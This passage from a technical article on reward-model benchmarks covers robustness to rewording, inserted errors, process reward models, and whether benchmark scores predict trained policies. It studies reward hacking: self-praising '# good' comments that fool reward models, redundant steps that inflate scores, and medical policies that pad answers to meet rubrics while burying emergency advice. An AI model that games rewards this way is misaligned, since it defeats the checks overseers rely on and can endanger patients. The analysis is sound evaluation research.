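Model A's score does not change when the correct answer is reworded, but it does not fall when an error is introduced either. Model B scores the original correct answer above the wrong one, so it would pass an ordinary pairwise item, but it scores the reworded correct answer below the wrong one. Only model C scores both correct answers above the wrong one. Stability under rewording is worth little by itself, since a model that gave every answer 2.0 would be perfectly stable.

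### Making near-identical pairs

In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, the correct description scored 4.48, and a version with one word changed to make it wrong scored 4.47. A pairwise benchmark would count that as a win, but if these rewards follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means only a 50.25% probability that the correct answer is better. Against the longer wrong version, which scored 4.66, the probability drops to 45.5%.

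Liu and colleagues made such pairs for chat by first having GPT-4o write correct answers to 519 factual questions. They then gave it 23 examples of corrupted sentences, including one that changes the knee's two cruciate ligaments to three, and told it to insert an error into each answer in the same way. Human annotators checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained the error, and dropped the question if either check failed. The paper reports 183 remaining questions in its text but 129 in its table, so the annotators dropped about 65% or 75%.

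Liu and colleagues made the mathematics and code pairs by sampling GPT-4o repeatedly and sorting its responses with known answers or unit tests. GPT-4o gave both a correct and an incorrect answer to 228 of the 984 coding questions. One of these questions asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect answer uses Python's built-in rounding and wrongly states that it works this way, when it actually rounds 14.5 to 14.

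Errors like this one are natural, but the two answers can differ in many other ways. Another item asks where tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The correct solution excludes x = 0, while the wrong one excludes x² = 1, and the two differ for several sentences. If a reward model gets the item wrong, nobody can tell which difference caused the mistake. Even the cat pair differs by a single word only in its short form. In the formatted versions, the correct answer mentions a Geiger counter and a hammer that the wrong one leaves out, so a reward model could pick the correct answer because it is more detailed.

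A designer can make more closely matched pairs in mathematics by changing one number or sign in a correct solution and carrying the change through to the final answer. *PRMBench* includes steps with a subtly altered statement and steps that omit a necessary condition. It also tests whether a process reward model accepts several different correct solutions to the same problem. Because inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, a benchmark should report accuracy on each separately.

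### How large the gap should be

Pan and colleagues' sensitivity criterion requires noticeably different rewards when a small change makes an answer wrong. Liu and colleagues require only that the correct answer get the higher reward, which is enough for best-of-N because selection depends only on the order of the rewards. Pan and colleagues' criterion is also ambiguous, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by 100 would turn the gap of 0.01 in the cat example into a gap of 1 without improving the model.

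A gap between two rewards is meaningful only relative to the spread of the same model's rewards. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) rescales the rewards for each question and treats two answers as equal if their rewards lie within 10% of the spread. It then measures whether a reward model separates better answers from worse ones and whether it treats equally good answers as equal. The rewards for the three cat descriptions span 0.19 points. If spread means the distance from lowest to highest, the gap of 0.01 is 5% of the spread and counts as a tie, while the longer wrong answer's lead of 0.18 is 95% and does not.

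The paper chose the 10% threshold because it gave unmodified reward models their best results in most settings. The spread of rewards depends on which answers are in the set. Adding a nonsense answer with a reward of −5 would widen the spread to 9.66 points and turn all three cat descriptions into ties. A steadier measure would divide each gap by the standard deviation of the model's rewards for, say, 16 ordinary answers to the same question.

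Some generative judges give a correct response and an incorrect one the same score when they score each separately. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct one of two long mathematics solutions 90.2% of the time when it saw both, but its accuracy was 64.9% when it scored each solution separately. Ties were common among judges scoring this way and counted as errors. A benchmark should therefore test a judge in the way a developer will use it.

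In training, the size of a gap can matter as well as its direction. Many training setups subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward. The policy that maximizes this combined objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a reward gap of $g$ between two answers multiplies the odds of producing one instead of the other by $e^{g/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, the cat's gap of 0.01 would raise the odds of the correct sentence over its one-word corruption by only about 11%. The gap of 0.18 would make the longer wrong answer six times as likely relative to the correct one as it was before. Multiplying every reward by 10 would change both results unless the developer also multiplied β by 10.

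Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, usually removes the scale of the rewards by subtracting the average reward for a group of answers to the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 4.47, 4.48 and 4.49 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of −5, 0 and 5. If the three answers are equally good, meaningless differences in reward affect the policy as strongly as real ones would. For model B in the opening example, the same calculation gives 1.36 for the correct answer, −1.01 for its rewording and −0.36 for the wrong answer, so training would discourage the reworded correct answer more strongly than the wrong one.

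A benchmark that gives extra credit for wide margins between rewards could favor the wrong models, because larger margins aren't always better. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a training penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each batch toward zero, which restrains unusually large rewards. A policy trained with the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model wrote answers 40% shorter on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, and its win rate rose by 7%.

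### Rewording whole answers

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 changes to RewardBench items. The changes should preserve either the meaning of the texts or at least the ranking of the two answers. Putting quotation marks around an answer may make it slightly worse, for example, but doing so to both answers shouldn't change which one is better. The changes fall into three groups:

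- Controlled changes follow a template, such as adding a meaningless phrase or a made-up social-media handle.
- Naturalistic changes imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typos and repeated translation into Spanish and back.
- Targeted changes apply to one domain, such as renaming the variables in a program.

Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models that were near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows the accuracy of three of them before and after some of the changes. The third is a generative model.

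| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | internlm2-20b-reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up social-media handle added | 92 → 90 | 89 → 88 | 93 → 93 |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Formats of the two mathematics answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
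| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the faulty one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The mathematics row gives the clearest evidence for reasoning tasks. In RewardBench, the correct solution puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one uses a "# Answer" marker. Swapping these formats leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it lowered the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by 22 points and did not lower internlm2's. Much of the Skywork model's apparent skill on these items came from recognizing the box.

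The comment test is harsher but fair, because Python ignores comments, so the programs run exactly as before, and a policy in training could easily learn to add comments praising its own code.

The paraphrase results are less certain because a language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand. Some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed which answer was better, especially as typos in 30% of the words caused a smaller drop.

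The scalar reward model with the highest accuracy on the original items also lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Even when two answers kept their ranking, their rewards often changed a lot, which Wu and colleagues warn could destabilize reinforcement learning. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current reward models, but a designer can apply the same changes to any benchmark.

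### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more stable by adding paraphrases of the answers to its training data and penalizing the squared difference between the rewards for an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained the ordinary way. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on the original RewardBench items and the second is accuracy on the changed versions.

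| Section | Ordinary training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Paraphrase training made accuracy fall less in every section, and the benefit extended to changes that the model had not seen in training. But accuracy on the original items dropped by 2 to 6 points, and in Safety the model did worse on the changed items too. A benchmark that reported only the size of the fall would hide this cost. (For Reasoning, the drop from paraphrases alone grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, though another table in the paper excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing.)

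A language-model judge also preferred the more stable model's best-of-64 answers to the ordinary model's. The more stable model's highest win rate across all the tests was 59%. When Wu and colleagues compared only answers within three tokens of each other in length, it won 58% of the best-of-64 comparisons on one set of questions and 57% on another. These samples contained only 100 to 250 pairs each, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

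### Process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran both kinds of test on two process reward models. They made eight fixed edits to ProcessBench solutions or their questions. The table gives the average change in the reward, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Should the reward fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
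| Use more words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attach an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | Debatable | −0.07 | −0.20 |

In one item, Jeff works 3 miles away and walks there and back 5 times a week, for a total of 30 miles. The edited question changes these numbers to 8 miles and 7 times, which makes the correct total 112 miles, but the solution still uses the old numbers. Both models gave the solution a lower reward with the edited question than with a completely unrelated one. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that changing a question's numbers affected a smaller Skywork model's rewards more than replacing the whole question did.

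Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent writing more reliably than correct logic. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Reward Under Attack*, introduced the eight edits as part of the PRMProbe auditing framework and reached a similar conclusion. The averages support this conclusion better for the Skywork model, which deducted only 0.15 on average for an unfounded assumption, than for the Qwen model, which deducted 0.78.

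There are three reasons for caution:

- The paper contradicts itself about unrelated questions. Its text describes Skywork as reliably penalizing them and Qwen as mostly missing them, but the averages show a larger penalty from Qwen.
- GPT-4o wrote and checked the edits, and people reviewed only those that moved the reward by more than 0.5. This review could remove a faulty rephrasing that caused a large drop, but not a failed corruption that left the reward unchanged. Both effects make the models look stable under rewording and blind to errors.
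- An added assumption can be harmless. One edit inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" into a remainder problem. The Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so it has little reason to lower its score if the calculation is still right.

Even if rewording ordinary solutions barely changes their rewards, it may matter more once a policy has trained against the reward model. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on 2024 competition problems using rewards from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, then tested it on problems from 2025. Its average reward was 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematics cut the reward to 0.472, erasing 43% of the gain. For the larger Skywork model, rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the reward by only 0.02. A designer should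 therefore also test rewordings of high-scoring answers, such as those a reward model picks under best-of-N.

Adding whole steps distorts a solution's score more than rewording existing ones. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made three changes to 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error. The table shows how often each change raised a solution's score by more than 10% without changing its correctness.

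| Process reward model | Redundant steps added | Steps reordered | Words such as "clearly" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The Qwen model, so steady in the rewording tests, has the highest rate for redundant steps. The way of combining step scores may explain part of the difference. If the overall score is the mean, adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{new}$ to $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$ changes it by

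$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{new} - \bar r\right)$$

If five steps average 0.60, adding five safe restatements that score 0.95 would raise the average to about 0.78. For the Qwen model, Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score instead of the average. Extra steps can't raise the lowest score unless they change the scores of the steps after them.

The 10% threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts but one from 0.92 to 1.00 does not. A model that gives many low scores can therefore look more vulnerable than it is. Reordering, which is meant to be a harmless edit, can also break a solution. Annotators read a sample of 500 changed solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. Some of the solutions they didn't read are probably broken too.

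The RLHFlow model's scores barely changed under any of the edits, but their correlation with correctness was only 0.10 to begin with. Shihab and colleagues therefore also measured how much each edit weakened that correlation. For Math-Shepherd, redundant steps lowered the average score slightly, by 0.027, but cut the correlation from 0.381 to 0.253. Neutral filler text cut it by only 0.012. A benchmark that tracked only whether scores rose would not have detected most of the loss in correlation.

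### Where the error is and how long the answer is

A reward model that catches an error in a short answer may miss it in a long one. *Long-form RewardBench* tests this on 100 questions, with answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The rejected answer contains an inserted false statement or harmful phrase, and the chosen answer has a similar but correct or harmless insertion at the same point. Without the matching insertion, a reward model could identify the rejected answer just from the break in the text.

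The test has 7,200 pairs, which equals one pair per thousand tokens of each answer for each of the two kinds of error (100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2). Each pair therefore probably contains a single error at one of several evenly spaced positions, although the paper's description could also mean that longer answers contain more errors.

The two models tested had different weaknesses. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was most accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which outputs a number, was less affected by length but caught errors more often near the end. The paper suggests that this model learned to focus on the end of its input because the pairs in its training data begin with the same question and differ only later. The experiment tested only one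 2024 model of each type, so it can't show whether all generative or scalar reward models behave this way.

The test leaves out reasoning questions because an inserted error would break the chain of logic. This is a serious gap for mathematics, where one early mistake can spoil every later step. A designer can fill the gap with naturally occurring errors from ProcessBench, which marks the first faulty step in each solution. The designer could pair each faulty solution with a correct one of similar length and report accuracy separately for errors in the first, middle and last third of the solution. This would show whether a reward model overlooks early mistakes.

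## Checking the benchmark against the policies that use the reward models

The direct way to test policy correlation is to use a group of reward models for selection and training, then compare the results with the models' benchmark scores. The benchmark's designer does this so that later users don't have to, since it takes far more computing time than running the benchmark. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run an 8-billion-parameter reward model through RewardBench 2, but each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours.

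### A procedure for the check

1. Choose at least 30 reward models for best-of-N, and as many as the budget allows for PPO. They should differ in type, starting model and training data, and most should be good enough for a developer to consider using.
2. Choose a policy and a set of held-out tasks that share no questions with the benchmark. The policy should get many of the questions right only some of the time. Malik and colleagues tried three well-trained policies and found that too many of the 16 answers per question were correct, so they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an earlier training stage of one of them.
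3. Sample the answers once and store them. Every reward model then selects from the same answers, at several values of N.
4. Start every PPO run from the same policy, with the same training questions, KL penalty and number of updates. Put the rewards on a common scale first, because the same penalty restrains a policy less when the rewards are larger. Run at least three random seeds.
5. Record the final policy as well as the best one along the way. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings. That shows what careful tuning can achieve, but it can hide overoptimization, because a policy that improves and then collapses keeps its score from before the collapse.
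6. Grade the policies with a measure that comes neither from the reward models nor from the benchmark's own judge.
7. Report the correlation, its sign, its margin of error and the number of reward models. Repeat the calculation without the weakest reward models, and state how much performance a developer would lose by picking the benchmark's top scorer.

More test questions can't make up for too few reward models, because each reward model contributes only one point to the correlation. For a Pearson correlation $r$ from $n$ independent reward models, the usual 95% interval is

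$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to a measured correlation of 0.70.

| Reward models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

### The measured correlations

Most published checks use fewer than 20 reward models. The intervals in the table below come from the same formula. The RewardBench 2 result for PPO comes from the paper's published scores. Kim and colleagues report r², so the table gives its square root.

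| Benchmark | Source | Reward models | How the policies used them | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| RewardBench | Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | 0.21 | −0.41 to 0.70 |
| RewardBench | Wen and colleagues | 10, forming 90 pairs | Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 (Spearman) | – |
| RewardBench | Wen and colleagues | 10, forming 90 pairs | PPO | 0.61 (Spearman) | – |
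| Three correct against three incorrect answers, strict accuracy | Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-64 | 0.97 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| The same | Kim and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| PPE, low quantile of category accuracies | Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimization, then users' votes | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
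| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |

The rows aren't a ranking of the benchmarks, because the studies used different policies, tasks and reward models. In studies that tested both best-of-N and PPO, the best-of-N results were more predictable.

The evidence for RM-Bench is the weakest. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. They compared the models' benchmark scores with how well policies trained on their rewards with PPO did on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The p-values, 0.07 for RM-Bench and 0.51 for RewardBench, are consistent with 12 data points, probably four reward models in three domains. The intervals in the table treat those points as independent, although each reward model appears three times. Even so, the intervals overlap too much to show which benchmark better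 predicts policy performance.

RM-Bench also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because answers to coding questions usually share one format. The reason is sensible, but three accuracy measures across three domains allow 27 combinations, and some would give a higher correlation by chance. A designer should fix this choice before seeing any policy results. The four reward models averaged 52% to 60% on RM-Bench, close to chance, so the check also provides little evidence about models that now score above 90%.

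In a separate test, Liu and colleagues checked whether a reward model's Hard accuracy on chat questions predicts how much a policy trained with it relies on style. They measured how far each policy's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto dropped when the grading corrected for length and formatting. Scores dropped less for policies trained with reward models that had higher Hard accuracy. This is a closer match between a benchmark measure and a policy's behavior, but the evidence comes from the same four reward models.

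Wen and colleagues had more data, though their 90 pairs reuse ten reward models that differ only in label noise. Their mean reciprocal rank is more useful to a developer who just wants to pick a reward model. It was 0.633 for best-of-N and 0.517 for PPO, while picking at random among the nine candidates would give 0.31. RewardBench accuracy therefore helped, but the highest-scoring reward model often didn't produce the best policy.

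Kim and colleagues also tested their policies on Gaokao-math, 390 translated problems from China's college entrance exam that were not in their benchmark. The degree of overoptimization, γ, predicted best-of-64 results well on both these problems and MATH500. For PPO, they trained on about 30,000 separate mathematics questions, and the r² between γ and the results was still above 0.7.

They then applied their design to code and safety, testing nine reward models with best-of-16 sampling. On code, it predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, its Spearman correlation with those results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation, so reward models with higher RM-Bench safety scores tended to select worse answers.

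The safety result is uncertain. With nine reward models, even a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.90. The policy test had only 200 requests, and a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, which Kim and colleagues blame for unstable results. The mix of requests may matter too. RM-Bench has 284 requests that a policy should refuse and 157 that it should answer, while the policy test had 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. A reward model that favors refusals would benefit more from RM-Bench's mix.

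### PPE and RMB

Frick and colleagues designed PPE to predict how users would rate a trained policy. One part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models' answers. The other contains 2,555 questions with 32 answers each. All the answers to a question come from the same language model, and each is automatically labeled for correctness. The researchers generally removed questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, partly because a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess.

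The second part plots how often the selected answer is correct as the number of candidates, K, rises from 1 to 32. It reports the curve's highest point, its value at K = 32, and its average squared distance from the best available answers. Comparing the first two gives a quick test for overoptimization. If a reward model peaks at 60% at K = 8 but falls to 54% at K = 32, it has lost six points by choosing from more candidates. Many reward models showed such a decline on the coding problems in MBPP-Plus.

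PPE can add new votes at any time, which keeps that part of the benchmark current and limits contamination. The check against trained policies is harder to renew, because it requires training new policies and asking users to compare them.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) evaluates reward models on more than 49 real-world scenarios, using pairwise and best-of-N tests, and reports that its scores correlate positively with policies' performance on alignment tasks. A language-model judge supplied the preference labels. If a similar judge also grades the policies, some of the correlation may come from biases the judges share, so the check should include a measure that doesn't depend on a language-model judge.

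### How one bad reward model can create a correlation

RewardBench 2 has the largest published best-of-N check. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 answers to each question in seven evaluations, including GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval+. The benchmark's mathematics score predicted results on these three especially well. The Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven evaluations tests those skills directly.

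The PPO check is harder to interpret. It covers 17 reward models, including some deliberately bad ones trained on reversed labels. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it averaged 38.0 on nine tasks, well below the starting policy's 54.1. The table shows Pearson correlations recalculated from the published scores with different reward models left out.

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
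|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All except the three weakest | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only strong models that match the policy | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Removing one reward model cut the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results from 0.72 to 0.21. Removing three changed it to −0.72, so among the remaining models, the ones a developer might choose, higher scores went with worse policies. The correlation with best-of-16 results stayed positive throughout.

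Other benchmarks have the same problem as RewardBench 2. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation with PPO results is also −0.72 for RM-Bench and for PPE's correctness test, and −0.81 for the original RewardBench. Frick and colleagues likewise found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among top reward models.

The last row shows where the negative correlation comes from. Nine of the 14 reward models were built from Tulu models, like the policy, and trained on questions similar to those used for PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all score between 59.5 and 60.7, so there is almost no difference in policy performance to predict. The other five reward models have high benchmark scores but yield worse policies because they don't match the policy being trained.

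A developer who picked the top scorer among all 17 reward models would get a policy averaging 54.5, while the best available policy averaged 60.7. That gap of 6.2 points is most of the 6.6 that training could have added. Picking the top scorer among the matching reward models would give 59.8, which is 0.9 below the best. In this experiment, the benchmark was useful for rejecting bad reward models but not for choosing among good ones.

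### Equal accuracy, different overoptimization

Pairwise accuracy measures how many comparisons a reward model gets wrong, but overoptimization also depends on which comparisons those are. Suppose reward model A makes random mistakes on answers of similar quality and has 90% accuracy. Model B is perfect except that it gives its highest reward to any solution that ends "the result follows from a well-known theorem", and 1% of the policy's answers are wrong solutions that end this way. On random pairs of answers, B would be about 98% accurate. The table shows how often B would select one of these wrong solutions.

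| Answers sampled | Chance that B selects one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

Model A makes more mistakes than Model B, but they are less harmful because they rarely cause a much worse answer to be chosen. Model B would score higher on an ordinary benchmark but do much worse under best-of-256 sampling.

Wen and colleagues found differences of this kind among reward models with similar accuracy. When the model trained on clean labels served as the true reward, true reward hardly fell under stronger selection for nearly all the other models. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped took that role, true reward fell noticeably for nearly all the others, which random noise alone would not cause.

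Generative reward models can also reach correct verdicts through unsound reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) compares two measures of these models, label accuracy and F-Score, with the performance of the policies they trained. Label accuracy counts all correct verdicts, while F-Score is meant to exclude those that rest on unsound reasoning.

| Test data | Label accuracy | F-Score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
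| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 |

(The figures are Pearson correlations with policy performance.)

The gap is large, but part of it may come from the choice of models. The models' label accuracies on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation with accuracy. The group also includes models trained with the paper's own method to reason more soundly. If those models formed a separate cluster with higher F-Scores and better policies, F-Score's correlation would be high even if it couldn't rank the models within each cluster. Testing reward models from other developers would settle this.

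### Reward models that don't match the policy

Malik and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that PPO depends on the match between the reward model and the policy. They always used Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the policy, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
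| Built from Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers, but using them in PPO improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for matching reward models. Malik and colleagues reran the Llama-based models with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap.

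The mismatch in this experiment is within one model family. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. All 17 reward models also use the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is harder to set up otherwise. A reward model from another family, such as Qwen, might do even worse, but the experiment didn't include one.

The cause is uncertain. The Llama-based models ranked the starting policy's answers well in the best-of-16 test, so the trouble probably begins as training changes those answers, although the two tests also used different questions. A preference for familiar writing may contribute. When Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 questions, each group of reward models ranked its own base model's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did. A Llama-based reward model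 might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama's style instead of toward better answers.

They advise developers to train their own reward model with the data and settings of a high-scoring one, instead of using that model itself. Developers would start from a model in the policy's own line of development and include training questions like those planned for PPO. A benchmark can help by publishing each reward model's starting model and training data beside its score.

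### Rewards that are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer $y$. The push that training gives to that number is

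$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the answer and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If every likely answer gets nearly the average reward, every push is close to zero. Here is an invented example:

| Answer | Probability | Reward from model A | Reward from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
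| Small error | 60% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Nonsense | 30% | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B gets only two right because it ranks nonsense above a small error. But the push toward the correct answer is 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.21) = 0.069 with B and 0.1 × (0.52 − 0.496) = 0.0024 with A, so it is about 29 times as strong with B.

Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second result is an extreme case, and its proof covers only simplified policies like the one above, with exact gradients. Their experiments with language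 models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the general pattern.

The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose it gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, the variance is 0.25. If the policy is right once in a thousand attempts, the variance is about 0.001, and training will be slow even though every reward is correct. This helps explain why, in the experiments, an imperfect reward model sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did. In mathematics, a reward model that gives partial credit for near misses could help a weak policy make progress on problems it almost never solves.

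The scale of rewards is arbitrary, so developers have to normalize rewards before they can compare variances fairly. One practical measure would be the share of a reward model's total variance that lies between answers to the same question. If most of the variance lies between questions, the reward model mainly separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help a policy choose between answers. Measuring this share with 16 answers from the intended policy to each of 500 questions takes only 8,000 rewards. A public benchmark could supply the code, but each developer would have to run it on their own policy.

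### When the benchmark becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. It can affect a reward-model benchmark in two ways, depending on who is optimizing.

Developers may tune reward models to a public benchmark. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The two scores agreed more closely for reward models the team had trained itself, without tuning them to the new benchmark, than for models from other developers. The team suggests that some of the other developers' models had been fitted to the first version.

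Designers can also overfit a benchmark to the measure they use to validate it. In tests by Kim and colleagues, strict accuracy tracked γ more closely than the matrix score did but predicted PPO results less well, with an r² of 0.74 against 0.83. They warn that a design fitted too closely to γ may work only for particular training settings.

The warning is sound, but these figures support it only weakly. With only ten reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.93, and the two formulas rank those models almost identically.

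Choosing the best of many designs inflates its score, which is a stronger reason for caution. Suppose 16 designs all have a true correlation of 0.70 with policy results, and a designer tests each on 14 reward models. If the errors were independent, the best of the 16 would have a measured correlation of about 0.89 on average. Kim and colleagues' designs share reward models and problems, which reduces the inflation but probably doesn't eliminate it.

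A designer can avoid much of this by dividing the reward models into two groups before starting, then using the first to choose the answers and the formula and the second only to measure the final correlation, preferably with a different policy as well. Reward models from the same developer should stay in the same group, because near copies in both groups would make the final test too easy.

### Medical policies that scored higher and answered worse

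The measure used to grade policies can also mislead, as an experiment on medical advice shows. Many developers now train policies with rubrics, checklists that a language-model judge applies to each answer. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes Qwen3-4B policies trained this way on medical questions and graded on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

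After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Anyone grading the policies only by coverage would have concluded that the reward worked. In reply to "My baby has a fever", one trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call 911 came only after more than 2,000 characters.

Summing rubric scores lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one of them is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that does this and meets three others scores 4 out of 10, while one that omits it but mentions seven minor points, such as rest and fluids, scores 7. The policy learns to add minor points because they are easier to get right.

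The experiment tested this explanation by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
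| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

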